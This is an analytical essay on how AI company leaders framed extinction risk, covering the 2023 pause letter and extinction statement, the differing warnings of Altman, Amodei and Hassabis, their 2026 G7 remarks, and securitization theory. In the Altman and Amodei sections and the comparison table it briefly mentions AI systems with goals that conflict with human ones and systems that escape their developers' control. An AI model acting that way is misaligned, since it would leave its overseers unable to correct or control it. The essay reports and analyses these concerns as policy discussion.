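Two months before the extinction statement, another nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, had asked more of AI companies. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that Hawley raised at the Senate hearing, called for a public and verifiable six-month pause in training, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent auditors would check. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

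The open letter's call for a pause applied to the few developers that could train a model larger than GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask anyone to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mostaque were among more than 1,100 people who had signed the pause letter by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023). The Decoder also found Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Gary Marcus and three DeepMind researchers on the list. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign, and O'Brien reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected a voluntary pause. Altman objected that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the 22-word statement he signed in May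 hardly contained more nuance and did not call for a pause.

Altman would have found the March letter especially awkward to sign, because it quoted his own company. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models. "We agree," the organizers wrote. "That point is now." By signing, Altman would have conceded that it was time for developers to agree to such a limit.

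The May statement did not repeat the March letter's calls for a pause, a moratorium and audits, or its criticism of the companies. The March letter had accused them of an "out-of-control race" and of making decisions that belonged to society, not to "unelected tech leaders". But the May statement warned of a more extreme danger, extinction, a word that did not appear in the March letter. The earlier letter had asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and develop minds that might eventually replace them.

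The three chief executives did not sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, but they later signed the extinction statement, which required no action from them. This does not show that they were insincere in either case. Someone can believe that AI might kill everyone and still think a six-month pause useless, perhaps because competitors would ignore it or because nobody had a plan for the six months. Bengio, Russell and Mostaque signed both texts, while Musk and Marcus signed only the pause letter.

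### What the sentence leaves out

A reader cannot tell from the 22-word statement whether governments, companies or scientists are supposed to reduce the risk, because its subject, "mitigating", has no agent. The risk comes "from AI", as if AI were a natural hazard. That fits the comparison with pandemics, most of which nobody starts deliberately. It fits nuclear war less well, since governments build the weapons. Companies also train frontier models deliberately. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that the signatories from industry were among the people best placed to reduce the risk.

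The sentence isn't addressed to anyone either. A "global priority" could be one for the United Nations, national legislatures, the companies or voters. The sentence gives no date or probability, so someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a thousand could agree with it as easily as someone who thinks it is one in two. It also doesn't explain how extinction would happen. Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI who favoured reducing any such risk, complained about this in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*. He thought such wording was bound to cause alarm and should have been more specific. Krueger would probably have replied that the vagueness was honest. He told O'Brien that he was not committed to any particular kind of risk and saw many ways for things to go badly.

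Most important for the executives, the statement proposes no specific measure, so people who disagreed about what to do could honestly sign it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, signed it after arguing in *Time* that March for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with air strikes on rogue data centres if necessary. Altman also signed it, though he had just told senators that he saw no reason not to train a new model.

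Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the statement without accepting what most readers took to be its main claim. Two days after the release, he explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison that put AI in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics seemed to him "a really low bar". He conceded that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

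Schneier's reading is strained but possible, because the statement ranks priorities and does not specify how large the danger is. The Center removed that ambiguity when it claimed, in the headline of its press release, that top scientists were warning of a risk of extinction "on Scale with Nuclear War", which is stronger than the statement they had signed.

A signature therefore committed an executive to very little. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not promise to slow down, let outsiders test their models, publish their own estimates of the danger or support any bill. A week later, the Center backed specific policies, such as making developers legally liable for harm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* explained that it did so separately from the statement, and the signatories had not endorsed those policies.

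Signing did, however, make it harder for the executives to call fear of extinction absurd later, and journalists and legislators can cite the signature if a company's leaders seem to have forgotten it. Heads of businesses rarely volunteer for such a constraint. All three names were still on the Center for AI Safety's page in January 2026.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released another short statement. Unlike the extinction statement, it called for a specific measure, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) found that six current staff members of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody from the leadership of those companies had. Nobody from Meta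 or xAI had signed, but Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, had.

Brevity therefore does not explain why the three chief executives signed in 2023. But a ban is about the strongest measure anyone could propose, and a pause is nearly as strong. Nobody circulated a sentence that combined a warning of extinction with a mild request, such as compulsory testing, so we do not know whether they would have signed one.

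### Does a company's business predict who signed?

The signatures only partly fit a popular suspicion in 2023, that companies selling access to closed models, which customers can use but not download, would talk about extinction and companies giving models away would not. The first group had something to gain from rules that made open models harder to release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta fit this pattern. Stability AI does not, because it was best known for an image generator that anyone could download, and its chief executive signed both the March letter and the May statement. Cohere is also an exception, because it sold closed language models to businesses and nobody there signed. CIO Dive noted that nobody from Hugging Face had signed, which fits because its main business is hosting open models. Nobody from its partner Amazon had signed either, although Amazon was selling closed models.

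Specialization in AI better predicts which chief executives signed. Eight of the fifteen organizations in the table are devoted almost entirely to AI, and all five chief executives who signed ran one of these. The other seven are large companies with older businesses to protect, and none of their chief executives signed. If five of the fifteen chief executives had been picked at random, all five would have come from the eight specialists only about 2 percent of the time.

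That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Google DeepMind is part of Google, and if we count Hassabis with the large companies, a pattern at least as lopsided would occur by chance about 10 percent of the time. xAI had not yet been announced when the statement came out. The choice of fifteen companies is also somewhat arbitrary, and it is easy to find a rule that fits once the names are known.

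Several of the signatories had also worked together. Hassabis and Suleyman founded DeepMind with Legg, and Amodei worked at OpenAI under Altman. They had spent years discussing the same fear in a small circle, and might well have signed the same statement whatever their companies sold. Altman wrote about this fear in a 2015 post, before OpenAI was founded.

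## How did the three chiefs' warnings differ in 2023?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the same one-sentence warning in May 2023, but their own warnings differed. Altman wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and wanted international inspectors for it. Amodei told the Senate that AI might soon help people carry out biological attacks. Hassabis compared the danger to climate change and proposed new scientific bodies. Some of the contrast comes from their audiences, since Altman and Amodei were both milder before senators than elsewhere.

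### Altman and superintelligence

Altman made his bluntest remark of the year in January, in an interview with the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC. He said the best case for AI was so good that he could hardly imagine it, and the bad case was "like, lights-out for all of us" (Fortune, 2023). He immediately added that he did not expect an AI to wake up and decide to be evil, and that in the short term he worried more about accidental misuse, but he did not explain how an accident could kill everyone.

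He was more specific in February, in an essay on OpenAI's plans for AGI that the organizers of the pause letter soon quoted back at him. He wrote that a superintelligent system could do grievous harm to the world if its goals differed from what its makers intended, and that an autocratic government could do the same if it built superintelligence well before anyone else. He acknowledged that some people in the field thought these risks were imaginary, but said OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential".

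Altman did not know whether AGI would arrive soon or far in the future, but he thought it would be safest if it arrived soon and then improved slowly. He reasoned that an early arrival might make it easier for developers to coordinate, and that there would be less spare computing power that a sudden breakthrough could use. This view was convenient for someone trying to build AGI quickly, though it had some merit. The argument about coordination is its weak point, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than three months earlier and its competitors had reacted by speeding up.

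Altman published his fullest proposal, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever on 22 May, six days after his Senate testimony. They wrote that within ten years AI systems might conceivably outperform experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They gave "the possibility of existential risk" as a reason to act before anything went wrong, but they did not describe how a superintelligence might destroy humanity, so readers who doubted the danger had no argument to assess.

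They were more detailed about the remedy. They said the leading developers should coordinate, perhaps by joining a project run by major governments or by agreeing to limit how much the most advanced systems improved each year. They thought the world would probably also need "something like an IAEA" to oversee any effort above a certain level of capability or computing power. This authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. It could track the use of computing power and electricity, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Companies could begin by following such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce them.

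Altman and his colleagues were asking for more than the comparison with the IAEA suggests. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites under agreements with governments, mainly to check that nobody is diverting material to weapons. It cannot license a reactor or order a country to close one. A body that could restrict the deployment of a company's software anywhere in the world would be considerably more powerful. Governments took decades to negotiate even the powers the IAEA has.

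Like the licensing scheme Altman had described to Senator Hirono, the plan exempted OpenAI's existing products and other models below a capability threshold. Altman and his co-authors thought existing systems posed risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted the authority to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

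Altman presented OpenAI as more careful than some of its competitors. In March he warned that other developers would not put the same safety limits on their systems (Mollman, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers working on ChatGPT-like*). In the May post, he and his colleagues gave two reasons for building superintelligence. They expected it to make the world much better, and they thought stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might not work.

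By 2026 Altman was still predicting superintelligence but talked more about who would control it. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* summarizes a speech in India in which he said that data centres might hold most of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028, and that centralizing power over AI risked ruin. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reported that in August he told a podcaster he feared a handful of companies or people would end up in control. He was now worried about companies, presumably including ones like his own, as well as the autocratic government with a decisive lead that he had worried about in 2023.

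Altman was still warning about the technology itself. In September 2026 he told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). He asked people to take OpenAI's word that much more capable models were coming. Outsiders had little way to check this, because they could not test models that OpenAI had not released.

### Amodei and biological weapons

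Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, gave two reasons for worry. The technical reason was that people might be unable to judge a system more competent than they are, just as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. If the system's goals conflicted with human goals, the result could be dire. The social reason was that rapid progress could upset employment and the balance of power between countries, and competition might push companies or governments into deploying systems they could not trust.

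Anthropic thought all this could begin within a decade. In a footnote, it put the chance of broadly human-level AI in that time above 10 percent, which is modest compared with the language of the main text. It also admitted that almost everyone who had said such things about their own work had been wrong, "often laughably so".

Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make AI safe. If existing methods were nearly good enough, the main dangers would be deliberate misuse and social upheaval. If the problem was harder, a large scientific effort might still prevent a catastrophe. But if nobody could control a system broadly more intelligent than people, Anthropic's job would be to collect evidence of this and "sound the alarm". It argued that it needed to work with the most advanced models to find out which was true, but acknowledged that this research might speed up the deployment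 of dangerous technology.

Amodei shifted the emphasis when he testified on 25 July to the subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he sorted the risks by when they might arrive. Bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, people might misuse AI for large-scale destruction, especially through biology. Later, at a date he did not specify, autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole.

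Amodei told the senators that this last danger might sound like science fiction but was "at least potentially real". Because it was abstract and distant, he thought governments should approach it indirectly, by practising on more imminent risks. He mentioned signing the extinction statement, but described it as saying that these risks were "a challenge humanity should not neglect". That is much weaker than ranking them with nuclear war, as the statement did. Hendrix's transcript of the hearing shows that Blumenthal raised extinction, as he had in May. Amodei used his opening remarks to talk about biology, which he said presented "an alarming combination of imminence and severity".

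Amodei said that making a biological weapon involves steps nobody can learn from Google or a textbook, which keeps many would-be attackers from succeeding. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could supply the missing steps, and found that existing models could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that within two to three years models would supply all of them unless developers added safeguards.

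He called this "a straightforward extrapolation", but his own figures allowed a wide range of outcomes. He measured the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together these rates imply roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year. Over his forecast period, power could therefore grow anywhere from about 30-fold (two years at the low rate) to 8,000-fold (three years at the high one). Even knowing the exact growth would not be enough to predict when a model could teach somebody a particular laboratory technique.

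The senators could not check the underlying study either. Amodei described it only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings. He had a good reason to withhold instructions for making weapons, but the public had to rely on Anthropic's word. In May 2025 Anthropic announced, again based on its own assessment, that it could no longer rule out this kind of help from its newest model, Claude Opus 4, and released the model with stricter safeguards. That was slightly sooner than Amodei had predicted.

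Amodei asked Congress to protect, above all, the national security of the United States. He wanted it to keep advanced chips, the machines that make them and trained models out of hostile hands. He also wanted it to require safety tests for new models during development and before release, and to fund better tests. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement, should oversee the testing. Amodei did not ask for licences, but requiring models to pass tests before release would effectively create a licensing system.

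He also conceded to legislators that strict standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", which might be necessary. He still thought Anthropic should build the technology because of its benefits, because America's adversaries would otherwise control it, and because the best protections against powerful AI often used powerful AI. He said that working at the frontier also allowed Anthropic "to see ahead and warn about risks".

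Amodei was the only one of the three to give a probability that year. On 6 October he told *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a technology podcast, that there might be a 10 to 25 percent chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Newcomer's *AI Kills Us All (with Daniel H. Wilson)* (2023) repeated the figure with his wording. The headline of *Ex-ChatGPT Researcher* (2023), from the conservative American site NewsBusters, changed it to a one-in-four chance of "destroying humans". This used only the top of his range and replaced a catastrophe for civilization with the destruction of humanity. A war or plague that killed a tenth of the world's population would surely be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization, but more than seven billion people would survive.

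In September 2025, at an event run by the news site Axios, an interviewer asked Amodei for his "p(doom)", which Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains as the probability that AI destroys humanity. He said he hated the term, then gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly" and a 75 percent chance that they would go "really, really well". We cannot tell whether he had become more worried since 2023 or had just stopped giving a range. Both times his percentages added up to 100, leaving no chance of anything in between, so they are probably better read as a rough expression of concern than as a forecast.

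Journalists still cited Amodei's 25 percent figure a year later in arguments about extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) set it beside an estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Amodei had specified neither an outcome nor a deadline. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed figures ranging from Hinton's 10–20 percent to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent, but pointed out that some people mean extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Ranking these people by their numbers is therefore a poor way to judge who is most worried.

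Amodei's framing otherwise changed little. In a January 2026 essay, he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilization-scale damage unless people acted quickly and intelligently, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reported that he also criticized the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for its exaggerated language. He had signed the best-known warning of that period himself, though his own statements at the time were more measured.

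### Hassabis and the climate

In January 2023 Hassabis told Time that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. He said AI was "on the cusp" of producing tools that could deeply damage human civilization. He compared some developers to experimenters who did not realize they were holding dangerous material, and said the public were their guinea pigs. Here he described the danger as coming from haste and carelessness, but he did not specify which tools he meant or what they would do.

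At this stage he proposed that his competitors be more careful, and he wanted people to see DeepMind as the example to follow. It had published "red lines" against using its technology for surveillance or weapons, and it had an internal ethics committee. But the magazine also described Chinchilla, DeepMind's research on training language models more efficiently. DeepMind's ethics board had discussed whether publishing it would help less scrupulous companies build more powerful systems. DeepMind published it anyway, partly because others already knew about the phenomenon.

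DeepMind's ability to set an example also depended on its owner. Talks about giving it a legal structure outside any single company's control had failed in 2021. An independent ethics board was reportedly promised when Google bought the company, but Hassabis would not confirm or deny that it existed.

In May, Hassabis told an audience at a *Wall Street Journal* festival that AI with human-level intelligence could be "just a few years" away (Bove, 2023, *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*). His forecast sounded more urgent than the ten-year horizon in OpenAI's post later that month, but the two are compatible because OpenAI's was for superintelligence, a later milestone than human-level AI.

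Hassabis made his best-known comparison in October, a week before the British government's AI safety summit, when he told the *Guardian* that the world should treat the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis and must not respond as slowly as it had to climate change. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported that he wanted international bodies like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research for governments, and CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva funded by more than twenty countries. Neither is a regulator, but Hassabis thought a body like the IAEA that audited AI systems might follow one day.

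Hassabis's proposal to start with a body like the IPCC was appealing because researchers disagreed about how dangerous AI was and governments had few experts of their own. But the IPCC's record is also a reason not to rely on such a body. Global emissions kept rising for decades after its first assessment in 1990. Governments could agree on the science, or at least sign summaries of it, without cutting emissions quickly enough. If human-level AI was only a few years away, starting this way might have used up much of the available time.

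The comparison was also awkward for his own company, because fossil fuel producers are a main source of climate change and few people would let them lead the decision on how to stop it. Hassabis preferred to talk about scientists. At an event in Toronto on 24 October, he said developers should use the scientific method at "this very pivotal moment in human history", according to Public Policy Forum's *Demis Hassabis on AI at 'a pivotal moment in human history'* (2023). He again rejected the Silicon Valley habit of breaking things and fixing them afterwards.

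Hassabis's company later described the danger more starkly than he usually did. Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, reported that the company's researchers thought AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and warned in a safety paper of existential threats that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a 2025 interview with Time (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*), Hassabis said that AGI would be the most beneficial technology ever invented if people developed it responsibly. In January 2026 he told Semafor (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*) that component shortages were slowing the industry, and that this "may be a good thing".

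He has avoided putting a percentage on the danger. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, he said only that the risk was definitely more than zero and probably not negligible. Lila Ibrahim, by then Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, was vaguer, telling Fortune (2026), "It's not zero."

### What separated the three warnings

The table covers what each man said or published with his company in 2023.

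| | Altman | Amodei | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Superintelligence that nobody can make safe | Large-scale attacks using AI, then loss of control | Powerful AI that damages civilization |
| How it might happen | Accidental misuse, a system with the wrong goals, or an autocratic state with a decisive lead | AI supplies the expertise that attackers lack; later, autonomous systems escape control | Developers release tools they do not understand |
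| When | Superintelligence conceivable within ten years | Biological misuse in two to three years; no date for existential risk | Human-level AI perhaps in a few years; no date for the harm |
| What needed protection | Humanity | US national security first, humanity in the long run | Human civilization |
| Remedy | International authority with powers to inspect and restrict; coordination between developers | Control of chips and models, compulsory tests, research on testing | Caution, then international bodies for assessment and research, perhaps audits later |
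| Role of his own company | A careful developer among less careful ones | A safety researcher at the frontier that can warn others | An example of responsible science |
| Probability given | None | 10 to 25 percent chance of civilization-scale catastrophe | None |

Amodei gave the most useful warning for a legislator because he described a mechanism and a date, so people could later check whether models had acquired the ability he described. Altman said only that superintelligence was "conceivable" within ten years, so he could hardly be wrong. Hassabis gave a rough date for human-level AI but never tied it to a particular disaster.

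Amodei's concreteness had a drawback. Most of his Senate testimony was about people using AI as a weapon, which a government could address by guarding the models and keeping them from foreign rivals. Those measures would do little about a system that its own developers could not control. He did suggest testing whether models could escape control, but anyone who remembered only his main recommendations might have concluded that America would be safe if it stayed ahead. Altman and Hassabis described a danger to everyone, which fitted the extinction statement better, but their approach required international institutions that did not exist.

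The remedies would also have affected the companies differently. The plan in OpenAI's May post would have exempted existing products and applied the strictest rules to future systems. Amodei's tests could have delayed Anthropic's next model. The first two bodies Hassabis proposed would not have restricted Google, although he was open to audits later. These differences alone are not enough to rank the men's sincerity. Altman was proposing the most powerful international authority of the three, and someone who thinks governments know too little to regulate well has an honest reason to begin with research.

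All three presented their own company as part of the solution. None of them proposed in these texts that his company stop, though Anthropic had allowed for a halt if safety proved impossible.

### Before the G7 leaders in 2026

On 17 June 2026 the three men made their case together to the G7 leaders at a working lunch in Évian-les-Bains, France. According to the G7 Research Group, this was the first time all three had attended the same G7 summit. Reporters were not in the room, so the public record consists of remarks that Axios' *New global order* (2026) confirmed, excerpts that OpenAI released, and accounts from people familiar with the talks.

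The three chiefs told the leaders that time was short. Amodei said AI models would be better than people at everything in one to two years, and Hassabis said three to five, according to Manthorpe's (2026) Sky News report *AI's most powerful bosses deliver message to world leaders*. Altman expected systems of "astonishing power" in another year or two. They talked about cyberattacks, bioterrorism, nuclear weapons and war. These subjects were much closer to Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony than to Altman's "lights-out" remark, and none of the published remarks mentions extinction. They may have said more in private, and national security was also the subject most likely to interest this audience.

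They still disagreed about the remedy. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to control access to the technology and "isolate common adversaries" such as China. Hassabis proposed a technical standards body, also led by the United States and supported by the leading laboratories, that could revise its standards every quarter. This was more practical than the IPCC-style body he had proposed in 2023, though it gave the companies a larger role.

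Altman told the G7 leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine", and added that technologists "don't have any special wisdom about humanity", according to excerpts in The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). But he now asked for less than he had in 2023. He proposed an international forum that would set standards for testing, provide expert analysis and help governments cooperate, rather than an authority that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment. He said that once safeguards were in place, "we must err toward human liberty".

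Manthorpe took that as a rejection of Amodei's plan to control access. Axios emphasized what the men shared, reporting that all three had urged Western powers to keep democracies dominant in AI. Both accounts may be right, since Altman could want democracies to lead and still want people everywhere to use the technology. However, he warned the leaders of a threat "more insidious than the technical risks": that the real dangers of AI would be used to justify concentrating power in a few hands.

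## Do the 2023 warnings fit the theory of securitization?

The warnings fit the theory only in part. A securitizing move needs both a threat to survival and a call for extraordinary measures. Altman asked the Senate for licences, which look more like ordinary regulation, and did not tell it that AI might end human life. The extinction statement, published two weeks later, named that danger but proposed no specific measures.

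### The two texts, part by part

The table checks Altman's written and spoken testimony and the 22-word statement against the parts of a securitizing move.

| Part of the move | Altman's testimony | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Existential threat | Not named; "significant harm to the world" | Extinction |
| Referent object | The world, public safety, national security | Humanity, by implication |
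| Urgency | Slight; more capable systems "maybe not super far" away | A "global priority", with no date |
| Extraordinary measure | Licences, tests and audits, if these count | None |

Altman came closest to naming an existential threat when he wrote that future models could be "significantly destabilizing" for national security, but a country can be destabilized without ceasing to exist. In securitization theory, the speaker names the threat and the audience decides whether to accept it. At the hearing, however, it was Blumenthal, a member of the audience, who named the threat, while Altman talked about jobs.

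The extinction statement fits the theory better on the threat and the referent object. It doesn't say whose extinction it means, but the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests that it almost certainly means humanity's. Urgency is harder to find. For Wæver, an existential threat has to come before every other question, whereas the statement puts AI "alongside" two other dangers. The organizers' preamble, reproduced in Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, does use the word "urgent", but it applies the word to the broad range of AI risks that people were already discussing.

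OpenAI's post of 22 May comes closer to a complete securitizing move than either of the other two texts, because it mentions existential risk and proposes an international authority. Yet Altman and his co-authors rejected stopping the development of superintelligence, which would have been a truly extraordinary measure.

### Threats and risks

Security scholars distinguish two ways of talking about danger, one of which leads naturally to emergency powers and the other to regulation. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, defined a threat as a direct cause of harm and a risk as a condition that makes harm possible. A river about to burst its banks threatens a town, and the mayor might order people out of their homes. Houses on the flood plain put people at risk even in a dry year, which the mayor would address by changing the building code.

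Corry argued that talk of risk is not securitization, because it promotes long-term precaution. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat such talk as a milder kind of securitization. In their scheme, adapted from a 2024 study of climate policy, a threat grammar describes direct harm to something people value and justifies secrecy or unconstrained action. A risk grammar describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precautions such as safety margins. In normal politics, people weigh the issue against other goods.

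Altman spoke to the senators mostly in the risk grammar. A model that can copy itself or help design a pathogen makes a disaster possible even if it has not hurt anybody, and Altman wanted developers to test for such abilities before release. He used the language of normal politics when he wrote that the benefits of existing tools vastly outweighed the risks. His testimony was a mild securitizing move on the broader definition, but not a securitizing move at all if Corry is right.

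The extinction statement is harder to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assign it to the threat grammar because it names extinction, calls for urgent action (as they read it) and compares AI with nuclear war, a danger that has justified exceptional measures before. That seems too strong, because the statement names no enemy and uses the language of insurers and safety engineers, "mitigating" a "risk". The comparison with pandemics could support either reading, since governments prepare for pandemics with stockpiles and disease surveillance but have also confined people to their homes during them.

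Talk of risk is not always milder than talk of threats, though. Hobson and Corry (2023) point out in *Existential security* that threats are direct and looming, while risks can be distant and uncertain, so a government that treats risks as security threats can find reasons to act almost anywhere. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to global surveillance and pre-emptive policing. Even a small risk of extinction might seem to justify drastic measures.

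### Is a licence an extraordinary measure?

*Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) says that governments deal with a securitized issue faster than usual and in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules. By that standard a licence is ordinary, because American companies already need the government's permission to sell a new drug, run an airline or operate a nuclear reactor, under laws passed by Congress. Audits are even more ordinary, since every company listed on an American stock exchange has its accounts audited each year.

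Altman accepted nuclear power as "a great analogy". In 1946 Congress took the extraordinary measures of giving the federal government a monopoly on fissile material and making a large body of nuclear knowledge secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954 and allowed licences for private reactors.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw the line between normal politics and securitization in a different place. They consider President Biden's executive order of October 2023 compatible with normal politics because its requirement that developers of models above a certain threshold report on their training and tests is similar to the duties of drug and aviation companies. But they think securitization would probably be needed before a government or an international agency could register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability, which is close to what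 Altman proposed.

Altman's licensing proposal could have reached further than drug regulation does. A drug company doesn't need the Food and Drug Administration's permission to make a new molecule until it wants to test the molecule on people. Altman would have licensed "any effort" above the threshold, which could include research that never left the building. American courts have also sometimes treated computer code as protected speech, so requiring a licence to develop software might have faced a constitutional challenge.

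Even so, Congress could have passed the scheme by an ordinary vote after hearings, and companies could have contested it in court. A strict follower of the Copenhagen School should probably class Altman's testimony as an attempt to politicize AI, by moving it from an area government mostly left alone to one it regulates. The international authority in the May post is a better candidate for an extraordinary measure, because states rarely let outsiders decide which products their companies may release. The pause in training that Altman declined to support at the hearing is also a better candidate, since governments would have enforced it if necessary.

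*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 and directed it to suspend foreigners' access to two of its latest models. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, describes the controls as temporary and says they shocked Europe. The order had a legal basis in export controls, an established tool. But one official imposed it by letter, whereas the agency Altman proposed would have needed an act of Congress.

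### How experts and governments talked about AI

Others, like the executives, mixed the language of risk, threat and normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 "speech acts" from the United States, including government reports, executive orders, statements by scientific and technical groups, and articles from CNN and the *New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk" or "adversary", some taken from securitization theory and others added after an initial round of reading. Then they counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together.

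"Security" was the most common code, with 1,367 appearances, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" had 575, "regulation" 457 and "threat" 383. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times, a ratio of more than nine to one. We would expect a ratio of about three to one by chance, since "risk" was about three times as common as "threat" overall. This supports the idea that people who talk about risk tend to have regulation in mind.

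Government texts differed in emphasis. In Biden's executive order, "regulation" made up 20 percent of the codes and "militarization" less than 2 percent. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3 percent and "militarization" 11 percent, and the commission referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute the difference mainly to the mandates of the bodies that issued the texts. They noticed that most of the threat-oriented texts came from Donald Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to test whether it made a difference who was president.

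Scientific and technical groups mostly described the threat as one to humanity. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, Chinese and Western scientists warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity" but recommended research and international governance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had founded an investment firm, was an exception, arguing in a 2024 essay for protecting the "free world", chiefly from China.

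This study is only indirect evidence about the three chief executives, because none of its texts came from an AI company. The closest is the extinction statement, which a nonprofit issued. The researchers also chose government documents that discussed AI as a matter of security or risk, so their counts cannot show how common such talk was in government as a whole. The texts ranged from a single sentence to long reports, so the long ones dominate the totals. The researchers did not report having a second person code the texts independently, which would have shown how much the results depended on one reader's judgement.

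*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, January 2026) compares official texts from the European Union, the United States and China, written between 2023 and 2025. Guo and Zhang used software to record which terms appeared within 15-word windows in each set of texts. The software then scored each pair of terms on a scale where 0 means that they appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 means that they always appear together.

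In the European texts, the term closest to "safety" was "health", with a score of 0.52. In the American texts it was "robustness", at 0.38. In the Chinese texts, the word *anquan*, which covers both safety and security, was closest to "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use similar words for different things. The EU regulates AI as a product that somebody must certify, the United States as a system that should work reliably, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They think this makes international coordination hard even for governments that sincerely want it.

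The American finding is fragile because "robustness" fell inside only 15 windows. If the window advanced one word at a time, as the counts suggest, a single use of the word would produce that number. The European finding is much firmer because "health" fell inside 975 windows. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match what regulators do in practice.

They also assume, without testing it, that stories of existential risk helped to put AI on governments' agendas. They list the twenty terms most closely tied to "safety" in each set of texts, and none of these terms refers to extinction or humanity.

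### Speaking for humanity or for the nation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, argued that warnings of this kind tend to fail when governments hear them as warnings about a rival. He had just finished his doctoral dissertation on the subject when he died in March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces his summary of the dissertation.

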